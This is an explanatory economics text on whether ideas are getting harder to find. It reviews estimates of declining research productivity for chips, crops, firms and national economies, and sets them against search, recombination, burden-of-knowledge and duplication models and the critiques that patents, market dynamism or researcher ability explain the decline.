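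*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applies the company method to Germany and China. One reason for looking beyond the United States was that it has led the world in technology since the Second World War and grew exceptionally fast afterwards, so its later decline might only be a return to normal. The German data come from an annual innovation survey of 64,902 companies between 1992 and 2017, half of them with 31 employees or fewer. Participation is voluntary and many companies drop out, which leaves between 230 and 1,317 for the comparison of two decades. The Chinese data cover 3,947 listed companies from 2001 to 2019, of which 332 to 601 met the conditions.

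In Germany, research effort grew by 1.5 to 4.9 per cent a year and research productivity fell by 2.4 to 7.8 per cent a year, depending on the measure of output. The average decline was 5.2 per cent a year, which halves productivity about every 13 years. Larger companies account for most of the decline. In China, effort grew by 21 to 24 per cent a year and productivity fell by an average of 23.8 per cent a year, halving every three years.

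Germany's figure is similar to the American one, and a country's former technological lead cannot explain both. China's is harder to interpret. The share of listed companies doing any R&D rose from 40 to 91 per cent between the two decades, and research budgets within companies grew severalfold. This sudden expansion probably led to a good deal of duplicated work, which would explain some of the fall that the calculation attributes entirely to depletion. Chinese companies were also catching up with foreign technology for much of this time, and had less left to copy as they approached the frontier. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the figure. When they compare 2010–2014 with 2015–2019, the decline is only 7.3 per cent a year.

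### Whole economies

For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure output as TFP growth, averaged over each decade from the 1930s. They measure research effort as national investment in "intellectual property products", divided by the skilled wage. That investment is mostly R&D, but it also includes the cost of making software, books, music and films. They find that research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 per cent a year, and that research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year.

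Growth in research effort accounts for most of the fall in research productivity, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. Research productivity halves every 13 to 14 years when it falls by 5.1 per cent a year, so the country would have had to double its research effort that often to keep TFP growth steady. It doubled its effort only about every 16 years, and TFP growth slowed.

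The decline was uneven. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, and it rose slightly in the 1990s, when information technology boosted TFP. TFP also changes for reasons unrelated to research, such as when workers move from badly run companies to better ones. The measure of research input leaves out foreign research, which also benefits American companies. Economists disagree about how much such national figures can show, but the direct evidence from chips and crops doesn't depend on them.

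Results from other countries are less uniform. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes a working paper by Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) that measures research productivity by dividing TFP growth by research effort for industries in Japan between 1996 and 2015. Research productivity rose in some Japanese industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. In manufacturing as a whole, it fell in Japan, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Results for information services were mixed, and in Germany research productivity was higher in the second decade than in the first. Twenty years is a short period for a measure as noisy as TFP, so these exceptions don't overturn the longer American series, but they are evidence against a universal decline.

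### Why the fastest field shows the weakest depletion

Research productivity falls by between 5 and 7 per cent a year for chips, corn and the US economy, but the estimates of β differ widely. The table uses the wide count of research for the crops and sales growth over three decades for the companies. The values of β come from the 2017 working paper, and λ is one throughout. For the crops and companies, the growth of the technology is calculated from the other columns.

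| Field | Growth in effort per year | Change in research productivity per year | Growth of the technology per year | β | Return to research, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.8% | −6.8% | 35% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed companies | 6.7% | −11.1% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy | 4.3% | −5.1% | 1.5% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat | 1.7% | −3.3% | 0.9% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans | 5.0% | −4.4% | 1.2% | 3.8 | 0.3 |
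| Corn | 4.2% | −6.2% | 1.4% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Cotton | 1.3% | +1.3% | 1.4% | −0.9 | – |

When research effort includes only seed research, β is 7.2 for corn, 6.8 for wheat, 6.3 for soybeans and 2.5 for cotton. Bloom and colleagues give no values for medicine, because β describes percentage growth but they measure medical progress in numbers of drugs and years of life.

Research effort grew between 1 and 7 per cent a year in every field in the table, while the technologies improved by 1 to 35 per cent a year. Most of the variation in β therefore comes from the speed of progress. Two industries that expand their research equally fast will have very different values of β if one improves 25 times as fast as the other.

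In the model, progress itself makes further progress harder, and β measures how strong this effect is. Each doubling of transistor counts raises the research needed for the next doubling by only 14 per cent, while each doubling of corn yields raises it about 23-fold. When β is low, moderate growth in research effort is enough to keep a technology improving very quickly, so the fastest-improving fields should be those with a low β. Bloom and colleagues add that demand also matters, because chips go into so many other products that their makers could profitably keep expanding research despite its falling productivity.

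The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, researchers chose to study Moore's law because it had lasted so long, and a field chosen for its success will tend to have a lower β than a typical one. Second, TFP measures economic value, while Moore's law counts transistors, and a chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily worth twice as much to its user. If a chip's value rose only with the cube root of its transistor count, that value would grow by about 12 per cent a year instead of 35, and β would be 0.6, which is still far below the figure for the whole economy but three times the published value for chips.

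A low β also gives less protection against a freeze in research effort than one might expect. If effort stops growing when a technology is improving at the rate g, the idea production function implies that after t years the rate of improvement is

g / (1 + β g t)

The rate of improvement halves once β g t reaches one. Since β × g is the yearly fall in research productivity before the freeze, this takes about 15 years for chips, 16 for corn and 20 for the US economy. The three would slow down on nearly the same schedule but improve by very different amounts in the meantime. Each measure would by then have grown by a factor of 2^(1/β), which means a 32-fold increase in transistor counts, a 23 per cent rise in TFP and a 17 per cent rise in corn yields.

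## Why further gains cost more research

The depletion parameter β measures how strongly past progress lowers research productivity, but it doesn't show why. Good ideas may become rarer, researchers may need more training before they can contribute anything new, or more of them may duplicate each other's work. In each case further progress takes more research effort, but the effects differ when a field hires suddenly, trains people faster or finds a new method.

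### Depletion as a search for records

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. He modeled research as a search in which each idea is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so an idea counts as progress only if it beats every earlier one.

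*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) had already presented the simplest version, in which the distribution never changes. After N draws, the next draw is as likely as any earlier one to be the best of all N + 1, so its chance of being a record is 1/(N + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. That chance is about 1 per cent after 100 draws and about 0.1 per cent after 1,000. Counting the first draw as a record, the first 100 draws produce 5.2 records on average, and the next 900 produce only 2.3 more. A team that makes 100 draws a year can expect 0.7 records in its second year but only 0.1 in its eleventh, even if its members are just as clever and work just as hard.

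Progress also depends on how much better each record is than the last, which depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. Under a Pareto distribution, the share of ideas with a quality above x is x^(−θ), so outstanding ideas are rare but not vanishingly so. A higher θ means a thinner tail, with fewer outstanding ideas. The best of N draws is typically near the level that one draw in N exceeds. That level is N^(1/θ) for the Pareto distribution and the natural logarithm of N for the exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail. For the normal distribution, it grows more slowly still.

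| Distribution of ideas | Typical best of 100 draws | Of 1,000 | Of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, θ = 2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Pareto, θ = 3.4 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Normal | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Going from 100 draws to 1,000 makes the best idea 3.2 times as good under a Pareto distribution with a θ of 2, but only 1.5 times as good under an exponential distribution. The next tenfold increase makes it 3.2 times as good again under the Pareto distribution, but only a third better under the exponential. Exponential growth in the number of draws therefore produces exponential growth in technology if the tail is Pareto, but percentage growth fades away if the tail is thin. Kortum proves that the Pareto distribution is the only one in which the typical percentage gain from a new record doesn't depend on the level already reached.

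The Pareto version leads directly to the idea production function:

1. The best idea is A = N^(1/θ), so the number of draws behind it is N = A^θ.
2. The percentage growth of A is 1/θ times the percentage growth of N.
3. Each year's draws are proportional to research effort S, so with suitable units N grows at the rate S/N.
4. Substituting A^θ for N gives g_A = (1/θ) S A^(−θ).

This is the standard equation with a duplication parameter λ of one and with β equal to θ. If the model is right, β measures how thin the tail of good ideas is. The estimate of 3.4 for the US economy means that the total number of draws since the search began must rise tenfold to double TFP. Other evidence suggests an even thinner tail. Kortum noted that econometric estimates of 1/θ were generally below 0.1, in which case a tenfold rise in draws increases productivity by at most 26 per cent. He calculated that at such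 low values, industrial research explained only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth.

### Recombining old ideas

Assuming a fixed stock of possible techniques is pessimistic, because inventions can become ingredients of later inventions. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to produce new ones. The number of possible combinations then grows exponentially. If a design can include or leave out each component, ten components allow 1,024 combinations, twenty allow about a million, and thirty allow about a billion.

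Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn this abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. A laboratory that can test 1,000 combinations a year would need about a thousand years to test every combination of 20 components, and a twenty-first component would double that time. The laboratory would never run out of candidates, but if each test takes a researcher's time, the number of draws still grows only as fast as research effort, and the arithmetic of records still applies.

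*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) combines the two models. Researchers learn the quality of every combination of the ingredients they have studied, so studying N ingredients amounts to 2^N draws. The best draw from an exponential distribution grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, and therefore in proportion to N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of combinations from about a million to about a trillion, which doubles the quality of the best one. Steady growth in this model doesn't require a Pareto tail, but it still requires a growing number of researchers, because the number of ingredients can grow at a constant rate in the long run only if the number of researchers does.

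The result is sensitive to how ideas are distributed. If they follow a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat thicker, the same search makes growth accelerate without limit. If they follow a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is much thinner, technology improves by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

One objection is that nobody can evaluate a trillion combinations. Jones replies that researchers can reject most of them at a glance, as what the economist George Akerlof reportedly called "chicken ice cream", and that chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. This is convincing for obviously bad combinations, but less so for a drug that looks promising until it fails in a trial, because finding out that a drug doesn't work can cost almost as much as finding out that it does.

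Patent counts offer a way to choose between the two models. If research grows by 4 per cent a year, the number of draws in Kortum's model eventually grows at the same rate, while each draw's chance of being a record falls equally fast. The number of new records each year, and so of patents, should therefore stay constant. In the recombination model, each record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires the yearly number of records, and so of patents, to keep rising.

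Patent counts once supported Kortum's model. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, and he cited similarly flat series for France, Germany and the United Kingdom. By 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them for inventions of US origin. Jones points out that, under Kortum's model, economic growth should have risen eightfold to match. Legal changes may have made patents easier to get, but the number of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, also rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. Even that series was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980, and Jones acknowledges that none of the available measures is solid. On balance, the counts are evidence against a constant flow of large improvements, but they don't show that testing combinations takes little research.

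*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2019 model by Koppl and colleagues that treats innovation as random combination, with no processing limit. In the model, technology grows slowly for a long time and then fast. This may fit the industrial revolution, but growth in the twentieth century did not keep accelerating.

### The burden of knowledge

The search model leaves out the time it takes to become a researcher. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time to invent, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues.

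He looked for both responses in US patents, using records of 2.1 million patents granted between 1975 and 1999 that name the inventors. The records don't include ages, so he searched a public website for birth dates and found about 56,000. He measured three trends:

| Measure | Change over time | How widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by 1999, up 35% | Rising in all 36 technology categories |
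| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | Rising in 29 of 36 |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | Down about 6% per decade | Falling in 34 of 36 |

The trend in team size is the most secure, because patents list every inventor. The age series covers only people whose first recorded patent came after 1985, when they were between 25 and 35. It leaves out anyone who first patented at a later age, so it probably understates the delay. Birth dates are also known for only about 7.5 per cent of US inventors. These inventors are not a random sample, because the search for birth dates needed a postal code, which patents give mainly for inventors who have not yet signed over their rights. Specialization is the hardest to measure. Jones used lone inventors because a specialist in a team may appear to change fields when only the team's project has changed.

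Differences between fields also support the explanation. Jones estimated the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and lone inventors of such patents were less likely to change fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

Age at first patent, however, was about 29 almost everywhere, even though people in deeper fields have more to learn. In Jones's model, people choose both their field and their education. Fields that demand more learning attract fewer people, and the reduced competition raises each person's rewards until lifetime incomes are equal across fields. People spend a fixed share of lifetime income on education, so they all spend the same amount, and those in deeper fields learn a narrower area. The model fits the pattern,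 but Jones built it to do so, and the uniform starting age is therefore weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

His strongest argument is that inventors started later and also became more specialized, which is hard to explain unless the amount to learn grew. If it had not grown, people who studied for longer should have known a broader range of things. Other causes could still contribute, such as cheaper communication, which makes large teams easier to run.

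Benjamin Jones also cites evidence of similar trends outside his patent sample. Nobel laureates have earned their doctorates at older ages, doctorates grew longer across the major fields between 1967 and 1986, and the number of co-authors has risen since the 1950s in virtually every field of science, engineering and social science. Charles Jones cites later research that also found that teams are growing and that each patent combines more technologies than before. These studies show the trends in more places and years, but the growth in team size alone does not show its cause.

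By a rough calculation, the burden of knowledge might explain a little over a quarter of the decline in research productivity. If a patent in 1999 was as valuable as one in 1975 but took 35 per cent more people, output per inventor fell by about 1.2 per cent a year. If inventive careers last 30 years, starting them 0.66 years later each decade lowers output by another 0.2 per cent a year. The total is about 1.4 per cent a year, compared with the 5.1 per cent yearly fall that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy. The true share could be larger if specialists also have less important ideas, or smaller if bigger teams produce better inventions.

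In Benjamin Jones's growth equation, the burden of knowledge has the same effect as a shrinking supply of ideas, so researchers cannot use economy-wide figures to tell the two apart. A high β may partly reflect the limits of human learning, which would not apply to AI systems that developers can copy after training.

### Duplication

Depletion and the burden of knowledge come from past progress, whereas duplication comes from the number of people working now. Duplication makes λ less than one. Suppose a field has 100 promising projects and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. On average, 100 researchers cover 63 different projects, because many choose the same ones. Doubling the staff to 200 raises the average to 87, an increase of 37 per cent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.45.

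The example also shows why λ may be higher in the long run. If the field has time to open up another 100 projects, for instance in new specialties, the 200 researchers cover 127 projects, twice the original number, and λ is one. The innovators in Benjamin Jones's model likewise avoid crowded areas because they earn less there. A sudden expansion, by contrast, puts the new recruits into existing projects and may also overload experienced supervisors and shared equipment.

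The values of λ in the literature discussed here are mostly assumptions rather than estimates. Bloom and colleagues use both 1 and 0.75. Benjamin Jones assumes that crowding reduces each person's output by an exponent between 0 and 1, which puts λ in the same range. Charles Jones requires only that λ be positive. This uncertainty hardly affects projections of slow, steady growth, which need only the ratio r, but it greatly affects projections of a sudden increase in research effort. A tenfold increase would at first make progress 10 times as fast if λ is 1, 5.6 times as fast if it is 0.75, and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0.5.

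Estimating λ therefore requires a jump in research effort over a period too short for the technology itself to change much. If a field doubled its staff and progress sped up by 41 per cent, λ would be 0.5. But results take time to appear, so measuring too early underestimates λ, while waiting for the results mixes in the effect of depletion. For example, λ would be close to zero for China's listed companies if duplication explained the whole fall in their research productivity, but they were also running out of foreign technology to copy.

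Duplication can't explain the whole long-run decline. If β were zero, research productivity would fall only because research effort grew, and for any λ above zero, it would fall by a smaller factor than effort rose. In the US economy, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. For duplication alone to explain this, λ would have to be about −0.2, meaning that additional researchers would have slowed total progress. For chips, λ would have to be zero, meaning that an 18-fold increase in research would have added nothing to the rate of progress. A fall in the average ability of researchers could add to the decline.

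### How a new field resets the search

New records become more likely if researchers find a method that improves the whole distribution of ideas. Under the Pareto distribution with a θ of 2, the best idea after 1,000 draws has a quality of about 32, and the next draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating it. If a new technique then makes every possible draw ten times as good, that chance rises to 1 in 10, and research becomes a hundred times as productive.

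After 1,000 draws with the new technique, the best idea has a quality of about 316, ten times what the old method would have reached in the same number of draws. That gain is permanent, but the chance of beating the best idea is back to 1 in 1,000. Research productivity can therefore recover suddenly even while good ideas are being depleted. The recovery in drug approvals after 2007 could be an example.

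Depletion would no longer slow growth if resets came often enough. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, describes the extreme case in which every innovation raises the whole distribution in proportion. Researchers then always search among techniques suited to the current state of the art, so a constant number of them can sustain constant growth. If the distribution never moves, growth with a constant number of researchers falls towards zero.

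Most technologies probably lie somewhere between. Suppose that each 1 per cent improvement in the best technology raises the distribution by κ per cent. The chance of a record then falls in proportion to A^(−θ(1−κ)), so β is θ(1 − κ). This may explain why β is so low for chips. With a fixed distribution, a β of 0.2 would mean a θ of 0.2, and half of all records would be at least 32 times as good as the one before. Chips didn't improve in such large jumps. If instead θ is 2 and κ is 0.9, meaning that the industry's search improved nearly as fast as its chips, β is still 0.2 but a typical record is a 41 per cent improvement.

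Finding a new field also takes research, and it may get harder. Charles Jones argues that one fixed distribution can cover all technologies, past and future, as long as people discover them in some order. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before telephones, radio and semiconductors. On this view, a reset is another discovery within the same search, and the research that led to it should count as part of the effort. Research productivity in the whole US economy fell over the past eighty years, even though the figures include the new fields of that period. Those resets were too small or too infrequent to offset depletion, but that is weak evidence about how large the next one will be.

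A scientific revolution could also relieve the burden of knowledge. Benjamin Jones suggests that a new theory might replace many separate facts with a simpler framework, so that students reach the frontier sooner. Better teaching could have the same effect. A lighter burden should let people start inventing younger and work in smaller teams, whereas a richer supply of ideas might do neither.

### How to tell the mechanisms apart

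Each mechanism, acting alone, would change research productivity differently when conditions change:

| What changes | Depletion | Burden of knowledge | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field doubles its staff with trained people | No change at first | No change at first | Falls at once |
| A field halves its staff | No change at first | No change at first | Rises at once |
| Staff stays constant for decades | Falls as good ideas run out | Falls as training lengthens and expertise narrows | No change |
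| People reach the frontier sooner | No change | Rises | No change |

Duplication should be the easiest cause to detect, because its effects reverse when a field shrinks, while depletion remains because the ideas already found are no longer there to discover. The trends in researchers' age, team size and specialization are reasons to think the burden of knowledge is real.

The burden of knowledge and the depletion of ideas both predict a decline when staffing is constant, so the most useful comparison would separate the two. A country that cut two years from scientific training without lowering its standard would allow that comparison. If a shortage of good ideas were the only problem, its researchers would gain two working years but produce no more per year. If their knowledge were too narrow, they could use the saved time to learn a second specialty, and their output per year of research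 should rise.

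## The case that ideas are not getting harder to find

In his Nobel lecture, the economic historian Mokyr (2025) described diminishing returns to capital as obvious, but called the same claim about technological progress "more controversial". This is partly because Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research effort rather than observing ideas directly, so anything that slows growth or inflates measured effort looks like a fall in research productivity. Critics suggest that good inventions fail to reach the market, that the average researcher has become less able, that research now covers more products, or that institutions waste talent.

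### Counting inventions separately from growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) splits the path from research to growth into two steps: how many patents firms get for their R&D, and how much firms grow when they patent more. The data cover nearly all US private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021, linked to the patents those firms received. They show the familiar puzzle that R&D roughly tripled while the growth rate of sales per worker stayed fairly flat. The paper then tests four meanings of "harder to find".

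| If ideas were getting harder to find | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms would get fewer patents per dollar of R&D | Patents per dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level |
| Extra R&D in a given firm would bring fewer extra patents | 10% more R&D went with 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s |
| Firms would patent less and less at a given level of R&D | Clear long-run decline in 2 of 18 calculations |
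| Patents would do less for growth | 10 points more growth in a firm's patent stock went with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker in 1977–82, and 3.7 points more in 2012–17 |

Earlier studies may have found a decline because the firms they studied were unrepresentative. Patents per dollar of R&D fell over the period among companies listed on the stock market, but these companies' share of US patents also fell, from 63 to 55 per cent. Manufacturers' share fell from more than 70 per cent to 30 per cent. Fort and colleagues also adjust R&D for consumer prices instead of skilled wages, which works against their result if skilled wages rose faster than prices. Patents per effective researcher rose by more than half.

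The third test is less reassuring than its score suggests, because one of the two declines appears in the comparison of patents with R&D spending, the most direct pairing of output and input. Patenting grew much more slowly than would be expected from the growth in R&D alone. Citations to the patents show no such shortfall.

If ideas are not getting harder to find, something else must explain why growth didn't speed up. Growth in firms' patents predicts 19 of the 70 percentage points by which patenting firms' sales grew between 1977 and 2017. This contribution stayed between 1 and 4 points in every five-year period. The part of growth common to all firms weakened, however, and turned negative after 2007 once Fort and colleagues accounted for changes in employment. They suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's inventions.

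### Why more patents can still mean falling research productivity

Fort and colleagues count new patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a percentage growth rate per researcher. The two measures can move in opposite directions when the depletion parameter β is between zero and one.

Suppose the stock of patents doubled while patents per unit of research rose 1.5-fold. In Romer's model, where β is zero, patents per unit of research would also have doubled. A 1.5-fold rise implies a β of 0.42, which still means depletion. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict more patents from more R&D, not faster percentage growth in patents. They report that the growth rate of the total patent stock did rise, with large swings. But that rate would have had to triple, as R&D did, for research productivity to stay constant.

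Even depletion this mild can produce the high β that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy. If a 1 per cent rise in the patent stock always raises TFP by 0.12 per cent, a β of 0.42 for patents becomes 0.42/0.12, or 3.5, for TFP. Bloom and colleagues' published figure is 3.1 (3.4 in the 2017 working paper). The similarity is a coincidence, because the doubling of the patent stock is an assumption and the 0.12 comes from the sales of individual firms in the first period. With the last period's 0.37, β would be only 1.1. Still, the example shows that the economy could have a large β even if the links from research to patents and from patents to growth were both steady.

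The new evidence counts against the bleakest interpretation of the 3.1 figure, that each researcher makes fewer inventions than before. Inventions per researcher may well have risen, while each invention added a smaller percentage to national productivity.

### Are patents a fair count of ideas?

Many ideas never become patents, because firms keep them secret or because the law doesn't protect them. Fort and colleagues accept that patentable ideas could be getting easier to find while more important ones get harder. Firms may also file more patents per invention than they used to, or patent offices may have become more lenient. Either change would inflate the number of patents per dollar, but would be less of a problem for the comparisons within firms, which allow for changes that affect all firms equally.

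To account for quality, Fort and colleagues also count citations from other firms' patents within five years, and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, because they increase as the number of new patents grows, even if the average invention is no better. Breakthrough counts partly avoid this problem, but they largely reflect one wave of technology. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell steeply, but ended above where they started. Manufacturers' share of all breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 per cent, while information companies' share reached 37 per cent.

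Fort and colleagues say the levelling-off after this surge fits diminishing returns within a maturing field. New fields then restart the process, like the resets in search models. Their evidence is therefore closer to Bloom and colleagues' than the two titles suggest.

The fourth test is the best defence of patents as a measure. If firms were patenting ever more trivial ideas, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, and it didn't. But the link may not be causal, since a firm expanding for other reasons can afford to patent more. Patents are decent evidence that invention has continued, but a poor measure of how fast technology advances.

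### How markets could waste good inventions

The magazine Asterisk discussed these findings in a December 2025 essay, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. In one example, breeders develop better seeds, but farmers don't buy them, because the farmers haven't heard of them or think they're risky. Yields would then stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

The essay's main explanation is that the best firms no longer win enough business from the others. Suppose half of an industry's workers are at a firm that makes 120 units per worker and half are at one that makes 80, for an average of 100. If the better firm expands until it employs three-quarters of the workers, the average rises to 110 without any new invention. The essay cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that the productivity of individual US firms grew as fast as before, but that less productive firms gained market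 share. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the economy's lost dynamism to lagging firms that fail to catch up with the leaders. The cause is unclear, but the essay mentions market power, regulation and weaker financing of promising firms as possibilities.

The essay relies on an April 2025 version of the work by Fort and colleagues, and reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977. The 2026 version reports the less impressive rise and fall described above. The essay also says that the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. This could mean that markets reward good inventions poorly, but it could equally mean that the average patent has become less useful.

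*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), by Ando, Bessen and Wang, gives another reason why productive research can bring little growth. In US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, firms' returns on R&D rose sharply, but so did rivalry between firms, and research went out of date sooner. If two firms spend more on research mainly to take customers from each other, each can earn a good return while the industry gains little.

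Poorly functioning markets probably explain some of the recent slowdown, but most of the long decline in research productivity came before the loss of dynamism, which economists usually date from about 1980. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, US research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Fort and colleagues' data begin too late to cover much of the decline.

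The size of the fall in research productivity also counts against the market explanation. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold, while TFP growth has slowed by a factor of 1.8. Markets could plausibly explain the slowdown, but to explain the whole fall in research productivity, they would also have had to cancel out the 23-fold acceleration in growth that the added research would otherwise have produced. They can hardly explain the figures for chips, where Bloom and colleagues counted transistors instead of sales.

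Recent data also pose a problem for the idea that the best firms are being held back. *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) reports that labour productivity growth in US manufacturing fell from about 3.5 per cent a year in 1987–2007 to nearly zero in 2010–2022. The paper separates leading firms from followers, and frontier industries from laggards, and describes the slowdown as broad-based. If the main problem were that good firms couldn't expand, their own productivity should have kept growing.

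### Have researchers become less able?

Hiring many more researchers may mean accepting weaker ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. Over the same period, the number of researchers grew sixfold and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

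Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. In surveys of graduates, people who left research for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are weaker than average. The spread of researchers' earnings also widened after 1960, as one would expect if the profession had taken in people with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model of career choice to these patterns and attribute most of the decline in researchers' average ability to the expansion of college education, which brought less able students into the pool of potential researchers.

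Bloom and colleagues had argued that dividing R&D spending by wages already allows for weaker recruits, because they earn less. Ekerdt and Wu's objection is that this works only if the wage belongs to a worker of constant ability:

1. A laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each and spends $10 million.
2. It later employs 600 researchers who are half as able. If the price of ability hasn't changed, each earns $50,000, and the laboratory spends $30 million.
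3. Dividing $30 million by the new average wage gives 600 researchers, which is just the headcount.
4. Dividing it by $100,000, the wage of someone as able as the original staff, gives 300, which is the true increase in research ability.

The objection is right in principle. But Bloom and colleagues get similar results when they use output per person instead of the graduate wage, which limits how large the error is likely to be. Output per person doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of ability either, though.

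Even a full correction for researchers' ability leaves most of the decline in research productivity. A 49 per cent fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year, compared with the 5.1 per cent yearly fall in US research productivity. If chip researchers' ability also fell by 1.2 per cent a year, the correction reduces the decline for chips from 18-fold to about 11-fold. The correction matters more in Ekerdt and Wu's own data, which start in 1960 and show a smaller decline before the correction. There it lowers β from 1.8 to about 1 and makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

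The 49 per cent figure is uncertain. The surveys that track people between jobs began only in the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades depends heavily on the widening spread of earnings. That spread can also widen because employers pay more for the same differences in ability.

In an appendix published two years later, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence that doesn't rely on pay. Scientists and engineers in a group of Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower scores on a military aptitude test than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this gap, because newer inventors have more to learn, but the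 test scores make it hard to dismiss the fall in ability altogether.

### Research spread over more products

The economists Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt developed a different defence of constant research productivity in the late 1990s. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and every product improves by 2 per cent a year. If the population doubles, the economy may have 2,000 researchers and 200 products. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 per cent a year. National statistics would show twice the research for the same growth rate, although nobody's work had become harder.

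Bloom and colleagues gathered data on individual fields to test whether growth in the number of products explains the national decline in research productivity. If it did, research per product should have stayed level, but it rose 18-fold for chips and fivefold for corn. Research productivity fell at rates broadly similar to the national one in every field except cotton. Growth in the number of products therefore seems to explain little of the decline, at least if these fields are typical.

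A defender of the argument could reply that each field contains many products. Breeders develop different corn for different climates, and chipmakers sell far more kinds of chip than they did in 1971. This reply is weak for chips, because a method for making smaller transistors can serve many kinds of chip. It is stronger for corn, but still not enough. Yield growth more than halved, so research would have become less productive even if breeders now worked on five times as many varieties and research per variety had therefore stayed constant.

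Company data are less useful for testing whether ideas are getting harder to find, because a growing firm often adds products. The fall in research productivity within firms could partly reflect research spread over more products.

### Institutions and incentives

Other critics accept that researchers achieve less but blame how society organises research. They argue that committees favour safe projects, scientists spend too much time applying for grants, and senior people control the money long after their best work.

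There is good evidence that the quality of a scientist's research declines with age. *Publish or Perish* (2023) examined 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades and found that quality falls steadily over a career. Simple averages don't show this because less able scientists stop publishing early, leaving the better ones in the older groups. The average researcher's late-career articles receive one-half to two-thirds fewer citations than their early ones.

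An ageing profession could produce less even if ideas were as plentiful as ever. But if citations are a fair guide to quality, replacing an entirely early-career workforce with an entirely late-career one would cut the quality of the average article once, by a factor of two to three, which is far too little to explain an 18-fold fall. Giving more grants to young researchers also has a drawback, because they are less able on average until the weaker ones leave.

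*Why It Matters If Ideas Get Harder to Find*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that ideas naturally become harder to find, and rejects the view that society is getting worse at research. The breadth of the decline in research productivity supports this argument. Grant committees may hold back university biologists, but the decline also appears at chip companies, which grant committees don't run, and among German manufacturers and American wheat breeders. For worsening institutions to explain the decline, they would have had to deteriorate in all these places at once.

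The short post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance. It holds that this balance explains only part of the stagnation of the past fifty years, since growth has accelerated over most of history. On this view, institutions may have worsened the stagnation without being its main cause.

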